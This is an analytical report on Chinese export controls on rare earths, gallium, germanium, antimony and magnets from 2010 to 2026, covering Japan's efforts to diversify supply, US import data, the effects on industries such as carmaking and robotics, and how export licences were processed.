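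Electric cars and wind turbines took off in the same years and need the same metals, so their growth might explain the surge in rare earth patents. Statistical controls account for part of this. The timing also suggests that China's export quotas played a role, because the surge faded after China dropped them in 2015, while the green industries kept growing.

An extra 7.4% is also a modest response to prices that had risen at least tenfold. Comparing industries can show that magnet users did better than, say, furniture makers, but not whether Japan benefited overall.

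Alfaro and colleagues built a model of world trade in which China is the only seller of rare earths. If technology cannot change, a Chinese export tax causes considerable losses abroad and large gains in China. If firms can redirect their research, the foreign losses almost disappear and China keeps only a modest gain. They set the strength of the research response to match patent data, so the result depends on the quality of those data. The 2010 restrictions raised costs and disrupted deliveries, and the evidence is fairly clear that they also pushed foreign engineers to make better use of the metals.

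### How Japan reduced its dependence

Japan began looking for other suppliers within days. By 3 October 2010 its officials were discussing new mines with Mongolia, and later that month Japan agreed to help South Korea survey possible deposits.

The most important deal was with Lynas, an Australian company developing the Mount Weld mine in Australia and a refinery in Malaysia. Japan invested $250 million in the company in 2011, according to CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan*. The money came through JOGMEC, a state body that finances mineral and energy projects abroad and requires them to reserve part of their output for Japanese buyers. According to Quartz, the deal saved Lynas from collapse. The refinery began producing light rare earths in 2013. Molycorp, which owned the main American mine, went bankrupt after prices fell.

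Manufacturers also used less rare earth material. Ifri (2012) reported that some makers of high-end glass replaced the cerium in their polishing powders with zirconium and other materials. JOGMEC supported recycling and research into substitutes. These efforts produced the 30% cut in Japan's rare earth demand that the IEA cites. Between 2013 and 2017, the Japanese company Shin-Etsu Chemical spent $117 million on a magnet plant and a refinery in Vietnam.

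Estimates of how far Japan's dependence fell vary with what they count.

| Date | Share of Japan's imports from China | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 82% | Rare earths shipped directly from China | Ifri |
| Around 2010 | Over 90% | Rare earths, UN trade data | Quartz |
| About a decade later | 58% | Rare earths, UN trade data | Quartz |
| 2024 | 63% | Rare earth metals only | CSIS |
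| Late 2025 | About 70% | Rare earths, Institute of Energy Economics | *Lessons from Japan's efforts* |

Japan had aimed to get less than 50% of its rare earths from China by 2025, but its dependence rose again. *Lessons from Japan's efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths*, a magazine article from late 2025, attributes the rise to demand growing faster than the new supply. Makers of missiles and fighter jets may pay extra for a safer source, but companies selling consumer goods in competitive markets probably will not.

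Some of Japan's remaining imports may also depend on China. Vietnam supplies 32% of Japan's rare earth metals, but in 2022 Vietnam sent all of its own rare earth oxide to China for processing. CSIS could not establish whether Shin-Etsu's Vietnamese refinery relies on Chinese raw material. If it does, Chinese export controls could interrupt imports that Japan records as Vietnamese.

Average shares also hide differences between metals. Lynas started with light rare earths, and Japan still depended overwhelmingly on China for heavy ones. A country could halve its overall dependence by buying Australian neodymium, a light rare earth, without reducing its exposure to a cut in supplies of dysprosium, a heavy one.

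### The controls of 2026

The second dispute began in November 2025, when Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could be an "existential threat" to Japan and justify a military response. Beijing objected strongly but at first did not restrict rare earth exports, perhaps to protect its trade truce with the United States.

On 6 January 2026, China prohibited exports to Japan of any dual-use item that could add to Japan's military capabilities. Japan protested. Chavez (2026) pointed out in *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses* that the announcement did not specify which items it covered. CSIS interpreted it as including rare earths, gallium, germanium, graphite, magnets and advanced manufacturing equipment. Because the rule is so vague, exporters have to guess whether officials will think a shipment helps the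 Japanese armed forces, and the safe choice is usually not to ship.

On 29 June the Ministry of Commerce named particular targets in two notices, both reprinted in the Shenzhen trade office's weekly bulletin. The first put 20 Japanese organisations on the control list, including four defence research institutes and several subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Electric and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Chinese firms may not sell them any dual-use item unless the ministry makes an exception, and foreigners may not supply them with dual-use items of Chinese origin. A trader in Singapore who resold dual-use Chinese magnets to one of these organisations would break Chinese law.

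The second notice put another 20 companies on the watchlist because, the ministry said, it could not verify who would use the goods and for what. They include the drone makers Terra Drone and ACSL, the machine-tool builder Komatsu NTC and five companies of the Oki Electric group. On top of the usual watchlist rules, their suppliers must submit a risk assessment with each licence application and promise in writing that nothing in the shipment will strengthen Japan's military. A company can ask to leave the list if it cooperates with checks.

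The effect is clearest in yttrium, a rare earth used in aircraft engines, medical equipment and chipmaking machines. China sent Japan 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide from January to September 2026, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier, according to Kyodo news agency figures in *中國1至9月稀土釔對日出口驟減98%* (2026), a report by the Chinese-language service of Russia's Sputnik agency (俄羅斯衛星通訊社). Japan's imports of dysprosium raw material from all countries fell 82% in the first half of the year, to 13 tonnes, and China supplied none in four of those six months, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026).

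Finished magnets held up better. News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July* gives the July tonnage, and China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026) gives the August tonnage.

| Material | Period in 2026 | Tonnes | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yttrium oxide from China | January to September | 18 | −98% |
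| Dysprosium raw material from all countries | January to June | 13 | −82% |
| Rare earth magnets from China | July | 111 | −52% |
| Rare earth magnets from China | August | 212 | −17% |
| Rare earth compounds from China | August | not given | −48% |
| Unwrought tungsten from China | August | not given | −95% |

The pattern hurts Japan's magnet makers more than its magnet buyers. Japan has the largest magnet industry outside China. Its motor factories can still buy many of their magnets from China, but its magnet plants can hardly buy the dysprosium and terbium they need to make competing magnets. Chinese officials have not said they want this result, but it fits China's old aim of exporting finished products instead of raw materials.

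A general shortage does not explain the Japanese figures, because China's total exports of yttrium oxide fell by only 26%, to 934 tonnes. Japan's share dropped from about 70% to 2%, while exports to other countries rose from roughly 375 tonnes to 916. Germany and South Korea both received more. *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett 2026) found that in the six months after the truce with Washington, China exported more magnets than in any of the previous four years, but divided them unevenly among its trading partners.

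The effect of the dispute with Japan on prices is harder to isolate, because China's licensing requirements of April 2025 already applied to every buyer. The dispute can explain only part of the fivefold gap between European and Chinese prices for dysprosium and terbium.

### What 15 years of preparation bought

The preparation gave Japan some alternative supply. Japan imported 204 tonnes of yttrium in the first half of 2026, down 74%, and if Chinese customs figures are right, very little of that came directly from China. Some of it may be Chinese yttrium that left before January or passed through a third country. Even so, Japan was getting about a quarter of its usual amount during a near-embargo by China.

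Stocks covered much of the rest. A large Japanese maker of electronic parts told Kyodo that it was still producing from its inventory but was finding raw materials harder to buy. In October the Financial Times reported that Japan's yttrium would run out within months, which the government's chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, denied. The Trump administration asked China to send more to Japan, partly because American supply chains depend on Japanese ones.

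Chinese export controls are probably harder to evade now than they were in 2010, when Chinese exporters got a good deal of material past the quotas. By 2021 the state had merged domestic production into four major firms, according to the Institute of Geoeconomics' *China, Rare Earths and 'Weaponized Interdependence'*. Four firms are much easier to supervise than a scattered industry. China also now has a national export control law, which it lacked in 2010. The market adjustment that Gholz and Hughes described depended partly on weak Chinese enforcement, so their finding may not hold in 2026.

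Japan has resisted China's political demands for longer than it did in 2010, when it freed the captain four days after shipments stopped. In October 2026, nine months after the new controls began, China's foreign ministry was still defending them as a way to prevent Japan's "remilitarization", according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). Better supplies probably helped Japan to hold out, but China's demand was also much harder to meet. Releasing the captain caused the government some embarrassment, whereas changing its position on Taiwan would affect its whole defence policy and its alliance with the United States.

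China has lost little so far. Its yttrium oxide sales to Japan fell by about 870 tonnes, but it made up more than half of that elsewhere. The delayed losses may be larger, as they were after 2010, when the shock helped bring Lynas into production and led Japanese companies to use less rare earth material. Further reductions in use will be harder, though, because Japanese engineers have already made the easier ones. Japan also planned to begin trial mining for new supply in January 2026, about 6,000 metres down on the Pacific seabed near Minamitori Island.

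## Gallium, germanium and antimony, 2023 to 2026

China also restricted three minor metals during its dispute with the United States over chips. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, added antimony a year later, and banned sales of all three to American buyers in December 2024. During the eleven months the ban lasted, American factories used about as much gallium as before, and buyers paid more for all three metals.

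### What the metals do

Chips made of gallium arsenide or gallium nitride outperform silicon chips in some uses. Some mobile phones use gallium arsenide amplifiers to transmit to the mast, radars need similar parts to send strong radio pulses, and some electric cars use gallium nitride chips to convert voltages efficiently. Silicon can replace gallium arsenide in some phones, but many military chips have no effective substitute for either compound, according to Schnebele.

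Germanium lets infrared light through, so manufacturers use it for lenses and windows in heat-sensing cameras. Optical fibre makers add it to the fibre's core to raise the refractive index, which keeps the light inside. Antimony is cheaper, and industry uses far more of it. Its main uses in the United States are flame retardants and lead alloys for batteries and ammunition. CSIS's *China's Antimony Export Restrictions* also lists armour-piercing rounds, night-vision goggles and infrared sensors.

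Shortages of gallium and germanium are hard to relieve because both metals are by-products. An alumina refinery with the right equipment can extract gallium from its processing liquid, but a tonne of bauxite contains only about 50 grams, so no refinery will process more bauxite just to get more gallium.

Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues (2024) estimated in a US Geological Survey report, *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*, that a 10% price rise increases supply by only about 4% for gallium and 7% for germanium in the short run. Over several years the response could be much larger, because refiners currently discard most of the gallium and germanium in the ores they process.

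The equipment takes years to set up. Metlen, a Greek aluminium company, plans to begin producing gallium in the third quarter of 2027, four years after China's first licences, and to reach 50 tonnes a year by 2028, nearly a third of China's net exports in 2022. European buyers have been slow to commit, according to Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026), and an American technology company has contracted for about a quarter of the output. A Japanese chemical company has since agreed to take up to 16%, according to Semiconductor Today's *Greece's METLEN signs second long-term commercial gallium supply agreement*.

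Antimony supply can grow faster, since about 15 countries mine it and China accounts for little more than a third of the total.

### From licences to a ban and back

The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022. The Dutch government published its own export limits on chipmaking machines at the end of June 2023, and a few days later China announced the gallium and germanium licences, which applied to buyers in every country. Each shipment needed a committed end user, so traders found it hard to rebuild stocks outside China. The price of low-purity gallium inside China also rose, from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to Schnebele.

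China announced the licensing requirement for antimony exports on 14 August 2024, this time without a major American chip rule just before it. Officials then stopped taking applications for most of October. A Japanese buyer did not get its first licence, for 20 tonnes of metal, until January 2025, according to the commodity price agency Argus Media.

The December ban followed an American measure most closely, coming only a day later (S&P Global, 2025). The Chinese notice forbids sales of any dual-use item to American military users or for military purposes. It also bars exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle", which leaves room for exceptions, and imposes stricter checks on buyers of graphite.

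After the Busan truce, China suspended the second clause until 27 November 2026. On 24 November it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The first clause has stayed in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, said the same in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) and added that the general licensing rules also remain. American civilian buyers can therefore buy with a licence again, as they could in 2024.

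The 2026 extension also departed from China's response in 2024, when it imposed a ban within a day of a new American rule. Washington had recently introduced new export controls related to AI, and some South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers had halted shipments to Chinese customers as a result, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). China's foreign ministry threatened countermeasures, but the commerce ministry extended the relief a week after a meeting between Trump and Xi. Beijing may have valued the truce more than retaliation, or it may have wanted to keep the threat of the ban for the next round of talks.

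### The Geological Survey's estimate

Before the ban, Nassar and colleagues used a two-stage calculation to estimate what losing Chinese gallium and germanium for a year would cost the American economy.

The first stage covers the world market outside China. They removed China's net exports, which in 2022 were 159 tonnes of gallium and 35 tonnes of germanium, and let existing stocks, spare plants and higher prices fill part of the gap. The price then follows from how much supply is still missing:

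new price ÷ old price = (1 − *n*)^(1/*ε*)

Here *n* is the share of supply lost and *ε* is the price elasticity of demand, a negative number that measures how much buyers cut back when the price rises. For gallium, *n* is 39.5% and *ε* is −0.53, so the price rises to about 2.6 times its old level. For germanium, *n* is 5.5% and *ε* is −0.245, so the price rises by 26%. Germanium's price rises less mainly because other countries had more stocks and more production of their own. In the model, stocks alone offset the loss of up to 58% of China's germanium exports.

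The second stage traces the missing metal through the American economy, using tables of what 405 industries buy from one another. The researchers assumed that the United States loses the same share of its metal as the rest of the world outside China. They then calculated the pattern of output closest to the old one that the reduced metal supply allows. Only part of the chip industry's output contains gallium, so that part shrinks first, and the loss spreads to makers of circuit boards, car electronics and computers.

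| Chinese exports cut off for a year | Loss of US GDP | Low and high estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | $3.1 billion | $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion |
| Germanium | $0.4 billion | $0.01 billion to $1.1 billion |
| Both | $3.4 billion | $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion |

The gallium loss equals about 0.013% of American GDP, and chipmakers bear nearly half of it. Higher prices cause only 6% of the loss. The rest comes from products that firms cannot make because they lack the metal.

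The estimate leaves out some harm, such as shortages of foreign-made devices that contain the metals. It also assumes that China stops selling to every country. The actual ban covered only the United States, so Japanese, German and Canadian firms could still buy the metals with a licence.

The Geological Survey has since used an assessment of economic effects to help decide which minerals to include on the US critical minerals list (Nassar, Pineault and colleagues, 2025, *Methodology and technical input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals*).

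### What American buyers got, and what they paid

The Geological Survey's annual summaries show what happened. The antimony figures come from Klochko (2026), in *Antimony*. The figures for 2025 are estimates.

| United States | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal imports (tonnes) | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 25.0 |
| Gallium consumption (tonnes) | 19.7 | 17.8 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
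| Gallium import price ($ per kg) | 432 | 365 | 439 | 580 |
| Germanium metal imports (tonnes) | 14 | 22 | 21 | 7 |
| Germanium dioxide imports (tonnes) | 15 | 14 | 11 | 17 |
| Germanium metal price in Europe ($ per kg) | 1,294 | 1,392 | 1,991 | 4,100 |
| Antimony oxide imports (tonnes) | 17,000 | 14,000 | 24,000 | 39,000 |
| Antimony metal price ($ per kg) | 14 | 12 | 23 | 55 |

American gallium consumption barely changed, and imports of the metal more than doubled in the year of the ban. Kumar and Kotasthane (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, conclude that China raised American costs but failed to reduce American use, which they attribute to a shift to Japanese, German and Canadian suppliers. China's share of American gallium metal imports had already fallen from 55% in 2016–19 to 18% in 2021–24.

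Even with those suppliers, the United States still depended on Chinese gallium. Germany stopped producing primary gallium in 2016, and Canada is not listed as a producer. The only primary output outside China in 2025 was about 3 tonnes from Japan and 6 tonnes from Russia, far short of the 25 tonnes of metal the United States imported. Most of the rest must have come from Chinese metal that firms elsewhere had refined, recycled or stored. Although the United States had diversified its refiners, China could still have cut off their supply.

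US imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell from 424 tonnes in 2022 to 110 tonnes in 2025. But China supplied less than 5% of them before the controls, so the controls cannot explain most of the fall. American firms made more wafers at home from imported metal, which also helps to explain the jump in metal imports.

The evidence on germanium is much less reassuring. Kumar and Kotasthane argue that American germanium consumption probably also held up, thanks to stockpiles, recycling and dioxide from Belgium and Canada, but the Geological Survey has published no consumption figures since 2021 that could confirm this. Combined imports of metal and dioxide fell by a quarter in 2025, from 32 to 24 tonnes, and the United States exported as much germanium metal that year as it imported. Tolcin suggests that buyers brought in extra dioxide ahead of possible tariffs on Canada, so some of it may have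 gone into storage.

Germanium prices also rose more than the model had predicted for a complete cut-off. The European price roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025, compared with a predicted rise of 26%. China's exports had not stopped, but in the first nine months of 2025 they were 79% lower than in the same months of 2023, and 28% of the remainder went to Russia. Stockholders may also have kept their germanium, whereas the model assumed they would sell it.

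Nassar and colleagues left antimony out of their model, though of the three metals it probably cost American buyers the most. If oxide prices rose in line with the metal, the 14,000 tonnes of antimony oxide imported in 2023 would have cost about $600 million more at 2025 prices. The United States imported nearly three times that tonnage in 2025, and some buyers were presumably building stocks.

China's controls do not explain all of these prices. Argus Media's *AI-Driven Demand Surge for Minor Metals* describes data centres as a growing source of demand for gallium and germanium. But AI demand should also raise prices inside China, so it cannot easily explain the fivefold gap between European and Chinese gallium prices in the spring of 2026. China had already suspended its ban on American buyers by then, so the licences were probably separating the two markets.

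### Through Thailand and Mexico

Some of the metal reached the United States by transshipment, in which sellers send goods through a third country to hide their origin or destination. Reuters investigated the trade in July 2025 in *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). From December 2024 to April 2025, the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, more than in almost the previous three years combined. Both countries mine little antimony and have only one smelter each. Both had become top-three destinations for Chinese antimony, though neither was in the top ten in 2023.

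According to shipping records, one of the firms involved was Thai Unipet, a Thai subsidiary of the Chinese producer Youngsun Chemicals. It shipped at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. The buyer was a Texas company that had previously imported most of its antimony trioxide directly from Youngsun Chemicals. The records do not show where the raw material came from, so they are strong circumstantial evidence but not proof.

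Levi Parker, who runs the American firm Gallant Metals, told Reuters that he got about 200 kilograms of gallium a month from China. Agents bought the metal, and a shipping company sent it through another Asian country labelled as iron, zinc or art supplies. Parker wanted 500 kilograms a month, but larger parcels risked attracting attention. At 200 kilograms a month, his supply would be 2.4 tonnes a year, equal to about a tenth of American gallium metal imports in 2025.

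Such trade breaks Chinese law but not American law, which lets companies buy Chinese gallium, germanium and antimony from anyone. China's commerce ministry announced a campaign against smuggling in May 2025 and accused foreign entities of having "colluded with domestic lawbreakers". Serious offenders can go to prison for more than five years, and prosecutors can also charge Chinese sellers who fail to check who the final buyer is.

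The campaign apparently did not close the routes, or closed them too late to matter. In 2025, American antimony oxide imports reached their highest level in recent years. Smuggling cannot account for all of these imports. The Thai and Mexican shipments made up roughly a quarter of American oxide imports in those five months, if imports ran at an even pace through the year. Belgium and France also make the oxide and could sell it to the United States openly.

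### Chips, weapons and delay

National import figures cannot show whether a particular radar or missile programme had to wait for parts. American arms makers were in a worse position than other buyers, because the ban on exports to military users stayed in force and their chips are the hardest to redesign. United Nations University, citing a 2023 Reuters report, noted that the Pentagon held a stockpile of germanium but none of gallium.

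The United States uses only about 19 tonnes of gallium a year, and a defence contractor needs a small part of that. Because gallium makes up a tiny share of the price of a radar, contractors could afford several times the normal price if they could find a seller.

The case that the controls slowed technological development is weaker still. Chip designers need very little gallium to develop a new gallium nitride transistor, and the controls did not restrict their machines, software or skills. Any harm would have been to production. Gallium consumption held steady, which suggests that production using it suffered little. Germanium imports fell and prices tripled, so some manufacturers probably made fewer lenses or wafers than they had planned.

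### What Chinese producers lost

Chinese gallium producers seem to have lost little. Their output rose from 839 tonnes in 2024 to about 900 tonnes in 2025. Most of it was for domestic customers, and Chinese manufacturers use gallium in magnets and solar cells as well as chips. But the export licences kept producers from selling more abroad, where the price was far higher.

China's germanium exports fell 79% by tonnage between the first nine months of 2023 and the same months of 2025. Because prices rose, the value of those exports at average European prices fell by only about 40%, from about $51 million to about $31 million, though exporters may not have received the full European price.

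Antimony producers suffered the largest losses, and competitors gained from them. The world price peaked at $59,750 a tonne on 4 July 2025. High prices had attracted several new smelters, many in Southeast Asia, and some customers had cut back, according to Fastmarkets' *Antimony 2026*. As a result, the price began falling four months before China suspended its ban.

China's antimony exports did not recover after the ban was lifted. China exported only 379 tonnes of antimony oxide in April 2026, according to SMM's *China's Antimony Ingot Production in February 2026 Sees Sharp Month-on-Month Decline* (2026), a bulletin from a Shanghai price-reporting firm. From 2021 to 2024, the United States alone bought an average of about 1,000 tonnes a month from China. SMM attributed the weak trade partly to Chinese firms' lack of interest in exporting. In June, SMM reported that some Chinese sellers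 were cutting prices to clear stock, with antimony metal at 108,500 to 127,500 yuan a tonne (about $16,000 to $19,000). Buyers outside China had been paying more than twice that the previous November.

American mines may gain market share later. A company in Montana began mining antimony in 2025, and another broke ground in Idaho with a conditional award of $80 million from the US Department of War. Washington has also put $29.9 million into a Louisiana plant intended to recover gallium from industrial waste. Kumar and Kotasthane argue that such efforts can succeed because China dominates these metals through low costs, not skills that others lack. They add that China could still ruin new producers by flooding the market with cheap metal.

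### The deadline of 27 January

The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, 17 days before the suspension of the metals ban does. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The day after China announced the extension, Washington said it planned new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20% on China, over excess manufacturing capacity.

The ban on civilian sales returns on 28 January unless the two sides reach an agreement or China extends the suspension again. The two-month extension is already too short for some buyers, because the commerce ministry has 45 working days to decide on a licence application. An exporter that applied on 30 November, the first working day of the extension, could still be waiting when the ban returns.

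## Rare-earth magnets, April 2025 onwards

China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony applied only to the United States, so American buyers could get the metals through other countries. On 4 April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for the magnets that contain them, wherever the buyer was. By May its magnet exports were 73% lower than a year earlier, and factories in the United States and Europe were running short.

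### A few grams in each motor

A permanent magnet is strong because the magnetic regions inside it point the same way. In a motor, the coils' magnetic field pushes against that alignment, and heat makes the alignment easier to disturb. If the magnet gets hot enough, some regions flip, and it stays weaker even after it cools. Engineers call a magnet's resistance to this its coercivity. Ordinary neodymium magnets lose coercivity so quickly as they heat up that makers rate them for only about 80°C, while magnets in a car's drive motor may have to withstand 150°C or more.

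Dysprosium raises coercivity, as Sanderson (2026) explains in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI. Dysprosium atoms replace some of the neodymium atoms in the crystal and hold their magnetic direction much more firmly. Terbium has the same effect in smaller amounts but costs more. Both metals also slightly weaken the magnet overall, so makers add only a few per cent.

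The dysprosium in an electric car's motor costs a tiny fraction of the car's price. The motor needs 1 to 2 kilograms of magnet, according to a US Department of Energy estimate cited by the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University. If a motor has 2 kilograms of magnet and 4% of that weight is dysprosium, it contains 80 grams of dysprosium, which takes about 92 grams of oxide to make. The oxide sold abroad for an average of $312 a kilogram in the first half of 2026, according to SMM's *China Rare Earth Export Review* (2026), so the dysprosium costs about $29. At the much higher European prices that the IEA reported that spring, it would cost roughly $100, or 0.25% of the price of a $40,000 car.

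Dysprosium probably accounts for a similar share of a humanoid robot's price. If a robot needed 4 kilograms of the same magnets, the dysprosium would cost less than $60 at SMM's price, and the robot might sell for $20,000.

Manufacturers cannot leave out the dysprosium without redesigning the motor. Engineers design a motor around a magnet of a certain size, strength and heat rating, and a magnet without dysprosium could fail in normal use. Switching would require a larger magnet or better cooling, followed by new safety tests. Carmakers could easily afford to pay ten times as much for the small amount of dysprosium they need, but paying more does not help if the shipment has no export licence.

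### The rule of 4 April

China's Ministry of Commerce and customs administration issued *Announcement No.18 of 2025* on 4 April, and it took effect the same day. It covers samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, along with their alloys, oxides and compounds. It also covers samarium-cobalt magnets, which arms makers use in missile guidance, and neodymium magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium. The controls have no minimum content threshold and no exemption for small shipments or friendly countries.

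Neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in most magnets, are not on the list. A magnet made without any of the seven elements therefore needs no licence, but proving this at the border can take time. The notice gives customs codes for the oxides and pure metals but none for magnets, so an officer cannot identify a controlled magnet by its code. Exporters have to declare whether their goods are controlled, and customs may hold a shipment while it questions the declaration. In *Progress in export license processing*, CLEPA, the association of European car-parts suppliers, reported extra checks on products that the rule did not cover. Such checks could add one or two weeks.

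The timing suggests retaliation, since President Trump had announced sweeping new tariffs two days earlier. The European Chamber's *Statement on China's Export Controls on Rare Earth Elements* (2025) described the controls as an apparent reaction to those tariffs, but one that also affected exports to the rest of the world. Sanderson argues that the legal framework was already in place and that the trade war merely let Beijing use it sooner. The rule's design supports his view, because Beijing could have copied its December 2024 ban if it had wanted only to punish Washington, whereas worldwide licensing lets it monitor and influence the whole trade.

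### The fall and recovery of exports

Magnet exports fell immediately. The rule took effect without notice, and Chinese firms had to prepare applications and get the ministry's approval before shipping.

| Month | Magnet exports, all countries (tonnes) | Change on a year earlier | To the United States (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | not given | −45% | not given |
| May 2025 | 1,238 | −73% | 46 |
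| June 2025 | 3,188 | −38% | about 350 |
| July 2025 | not given | not given | 619 |
| August 2025 | 6,146 | not given | about 590 |
| September 2025 | about 5,770 | +17.5% | not given |
| October 2025 | 5,473 | not given | highest in nine months |

The April figure is from Euronews (2025), which also reported that May's total was the lowest since early 2020. Reuters' *China's exports of rare earth magnets to the US surge in June* (2025) gives the global totals for May and June, and S&P Global's *Chinese exports of rare earth magnets rebound in July* (2025) gives the American figure for July. The August total is from Trading Economics' *China's Rare Earth Exports Drop 6.1% MoM in September*, and October's is from Reuters' *China's October rare earth magnet exports fall, but US shipments surge*. The approximate figures are calculated from the percentage changes in these and later reports.

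The export totals understate the effect of the licensing rules because customs data combine controlled and uncontrolled rare earth magnets. If exporters kept shipping the uncontrolled kind, exports of magnets containing dysprosium or terbium must have fallen by more than 73% in May. The United States had the largest drop, receiving about a twelfth of its usual supply that month.

By July, American buyers were getting slightly more magnets than a year earlier, and in August total exports were the highest in seven months. Exports dipped in September as officials began examining export applications more strictly, and in October China announced much wider rules.

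### Car plants without magnets

Ford's Chicago plant, which builds the Explorer, stopped for a week in May 2025. A supplier had run out of magnets for parts such as brakes, steering, power seats and fuel injectors, according to Ford Authority (2025), citing the New York Times. The Explorer is not an electric car, so the shortage affected more than drive motors. Cars also use magnets in many small motors, and a plant cannot ship a car without parts such as brakes.

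Ford may have lost less output than the stoppage suggests. Argus' *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant* reports that the company described the closure as a planned week of downtime that it had brought forward. If so, the plant may have built almost as many cars over the year. But Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, was still worried about supply a month later. "We have had to shut down factories," he told Bloomberg on 13 June, without naming them. He described the supply as hand-to-mouth (Naughton and Miller, 2025, *Ford CEO says rare earth supply is 'day to day'*).

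Other carmakers outside China also halted part of their production, according to Reuters. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) estimates that Europe gets 98% of its rare earth magnets from China. European suppliers spent June trying to avoid wider stoppages. By the end of the month they had enough licences to prevent the shutdowns they had predicted, although hundreds of applications were still pending, Reuters reported in *China's rare earths are flowing again, but not freely*. Sanderson found that British firms mostly faced delays and were not cut off, though his interviews were not a representative sample.

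The stoppages were mostly short because firms had some stock and licences began to arrive after about two months. Even a short delay can be expensive, because a parts maker that delivers late may owe its customer compensation. Zhou (2026), in a briefing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, warns that a government export restriction does not automatically excuse late delivery. The parts maker's liability depends on the wording of its contracts. Export statistics do not include this compensation, and a firm may still be paying it after the magnets arrive.

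### Tesla's Optimus

Elon Musk's statement to investors on 22 April 2025 is the clearest evidence that the controls affected robots. He said the magnet shortage had affected Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, because the actuators in its arms use permanent magnets (Adamas Intelligence's *Musk on rare earth export restrictions* (2025)). Tesla was seeking an export licence, and China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used for military purposes.

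Musk said that the arms of Tesla's Optimus robot need rare-earth magnets, though its cars could mostly do without them. *Elon Musk says Tesla will have 'thousands' of Optimus robots* (McKenna, 2025) reports his explanation that the motors have to fit in a small space without overheating or breaking. A car has room for a larger motor with a weaker magnet, but a heavier motor in a robot's elbow would also require a stronger motor in the shoulder, which has to lift it.

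It is unclear how much time Tesla lost. Musk gave no figure, and on the same call he still promised thousands of robots by the end of the year. He also said that production moves only as fast as its slowest part, and magnets were one of many parts. A Shanghai export-control lawyer expected licences for the United States to take at least six months, but JL Mag, a Chinese magnet maker that supplies Tesla, reported licences for American shipments by mid-June, after about ten weeks. It did not say whether they covered Optimus.

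The controls could slow robot development as well as production, though Musk's remarks do not establish that they slowed development. A developer still building prototypes needs few magnets, so even a small stock lasts a long time. But a licence for 5 kilograms takes as much paperwork as one for 5 tonnes, and a developer that changes its motor every few months may need magnets of a new shape each time.

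### How exporters got a licence

The Chinese exporter applies for the export licence, but the foreign customer has to supply most of the information. Zhou lists incomplete or inconsistent paperwork among the most common causes of delay. For a car part, the end user may be several companies away from the magnet maker, so each firm in between has to pass on details about its own customer.

Some applicants thought the ministry asked for too much information. Euronews reported requests for commercially sensitive technical details and rejections on unclear procedural grounds. Motor drawings and order forecasts would be useful to a competitor, and many applicants compete with Chinese firms. Nobody has shown that officials passed such details on, but firms had to weigh that risk against the risk of halting production.

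The official time limit of 45 working days was enough on its own to cause a shortage. Counted from 4 April, it ended around 11 June, so the ministry could have left even the first applications unanswered until the London trade talks without missing a deadline. Applications also arrived faster than officials could process them. *China rare earths magnets maker receives export licences*, a Reuters report in Prothom Alo, said that thousands were piling up for review in June.

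Estimates of the approval rate for export licences vary widely. CLEPA put it at about 25% for European car suppliers in early June and 60% by the end of the month. In September, Table.Media's *Survey* (2025) reported that 19 of 141 applications (13%) in a survey by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China had succeeded. The 60% and 13% figures probably describe different groups, because car-parts makers had priority by the summer and firms that got their licences quickly had little reason to take problems to the chamber. The September figure is better evidence of how long a difficult case could last than of the average approval rate.

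Reuters found in June 2025 that applications also took longer if the end user was American or if the goods passed through a third country such as India. Chinese officials may have feared diversion to the American armed forces, or may have been delaying American firms' applications to gain leverage in the trade talks. The European Union was promised faster treatment at a summit in July, but Fortune (2025) reported in September that European companies were still struggling. Taylor Wessing (2025) had described the planned "green channel" for European exports as conceptual in June, and in April 2026 Zhou still could not say whether it saved time.

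In a chamber survey of about 130 firms, published in December 2025, 40% of respondents said approval took longer than the official 45 days, and 40% said the controls had added more than two months to deliveries (Porylo, *China Export Controls Concerning*). However, the ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, said that to his knowledge the government had approved compliant applications for civilian use in a timely manner (Wang 2025, China Daily). Both statements could be true, because the ministry decides which applications are compliant and when the 45 days begin.

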